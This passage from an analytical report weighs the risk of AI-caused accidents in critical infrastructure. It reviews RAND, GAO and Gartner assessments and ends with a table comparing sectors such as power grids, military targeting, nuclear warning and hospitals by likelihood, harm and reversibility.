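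NISO's *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure (Rand Analysis)* (2024) summarises one of the study's main assumptions, that AI will very likely still be "narrow", or built for limited tasks, at the end of the study's ten-year period. The distinction between narrow and general AI is already less clear, since a general-purpose language model can now rank a control room's alarms or write an intelligence report. If infrastructure companies come to rely on a few such models for many different jobs, common-mode failures, in which one flaw disrupts many systems at once, would be a bigger danger than the study's assumption implies.

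*The use of AI for improving energy security*, another RAND report, by van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues (2024), lists unexplained or unexpected actions and dependence on suppliers among the risks of AI in energy. Official assessments haven't supplied the missing figures. The Government Accountability Office found in December 2024 that the Department of Homeland Security's guidance for assessing AI risks to infrastructure did not direct agencies to fully measure either the possible harm of an attack or its probability.

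The consulting firm Gartner has made the much bolder prediction that by 2028, a misconfigured AI system will shut down critical infrastructure across a G20 country (IT Brief Australia, *Gartner warns misconfigured AI could halt G20 power*, 2026). Gartner says this might happen if a model mistook normal demand for instability and cut off whole regions unnecessarily.

The mechanism is plausible, but Gartner has published neither a method nor a probability for the forecast. Its example also assumes that AI already influences decisions about isolating parts of the grid and shedding load, which North American operators still seem to leave to people and conventional software. For the forecast to come true by 2028, a country would have to install such a system widely and soon, and then its conventional safeguards would have to fail. That could happen, but the record of past blackouts gives no reason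 to consider it the most likely outcome.

### The sectors compared

The likelihoods in this table are rough judgements, not measured rates. They refer to serious accidents that AI contributes to, at today's level of AI use.

| Setting | Exposure to AI | Likelihood | Typical harm | Worst case | Can people reverse it? | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids | Wide in forecasting, very limited in control | Low | A local outage or higher costs | Tens of millions of people without power for days, and hundreds of deaths or more in extreme weather | Supply usually returns within hours or days, unless equipment is damaged | Good on blackouts, almost none on AI |
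| Military targeting | High and growing | Moderate to high in wartime | Several deaths from one mistaken strike | More than a hundred deaths, or a wider war | No | Poor, because of secrecy and disputed counts |
| Nuclear warning and command | Largely unknown | Very low, but extremely uncertain | A false alarm that officers catch | Hundreds of millions of deaths or more | No | Very poor on likelihood |
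| Trading | High | High for small errors, low for market-wide ones | Losses at one firm | A market crash that spreads to the wider economy | Partly, since exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades | Good on trading failures, limited on AI's part in them |
| Aviation | Low in flight controls | Very low | Delays or a near miss | Hundreds of deaths in one crash | No, but regulators can ground a fleet | Very good on crashes, little on AI |
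| Road vehicles | Moderate and growing | High in total, low per mile | Injuries or one death | Many crashes from one faulty update | No, but companies can withdraw the software | Good on injuries, still thin on deaths |
| Hospitals | Moderate to high | Probably high, often unnoticed | A late or wrong diagnosis for one patient | The same error at hundreds of hospitals | Sometimes, if staff notice in time | Mixed, because illness hides errors |
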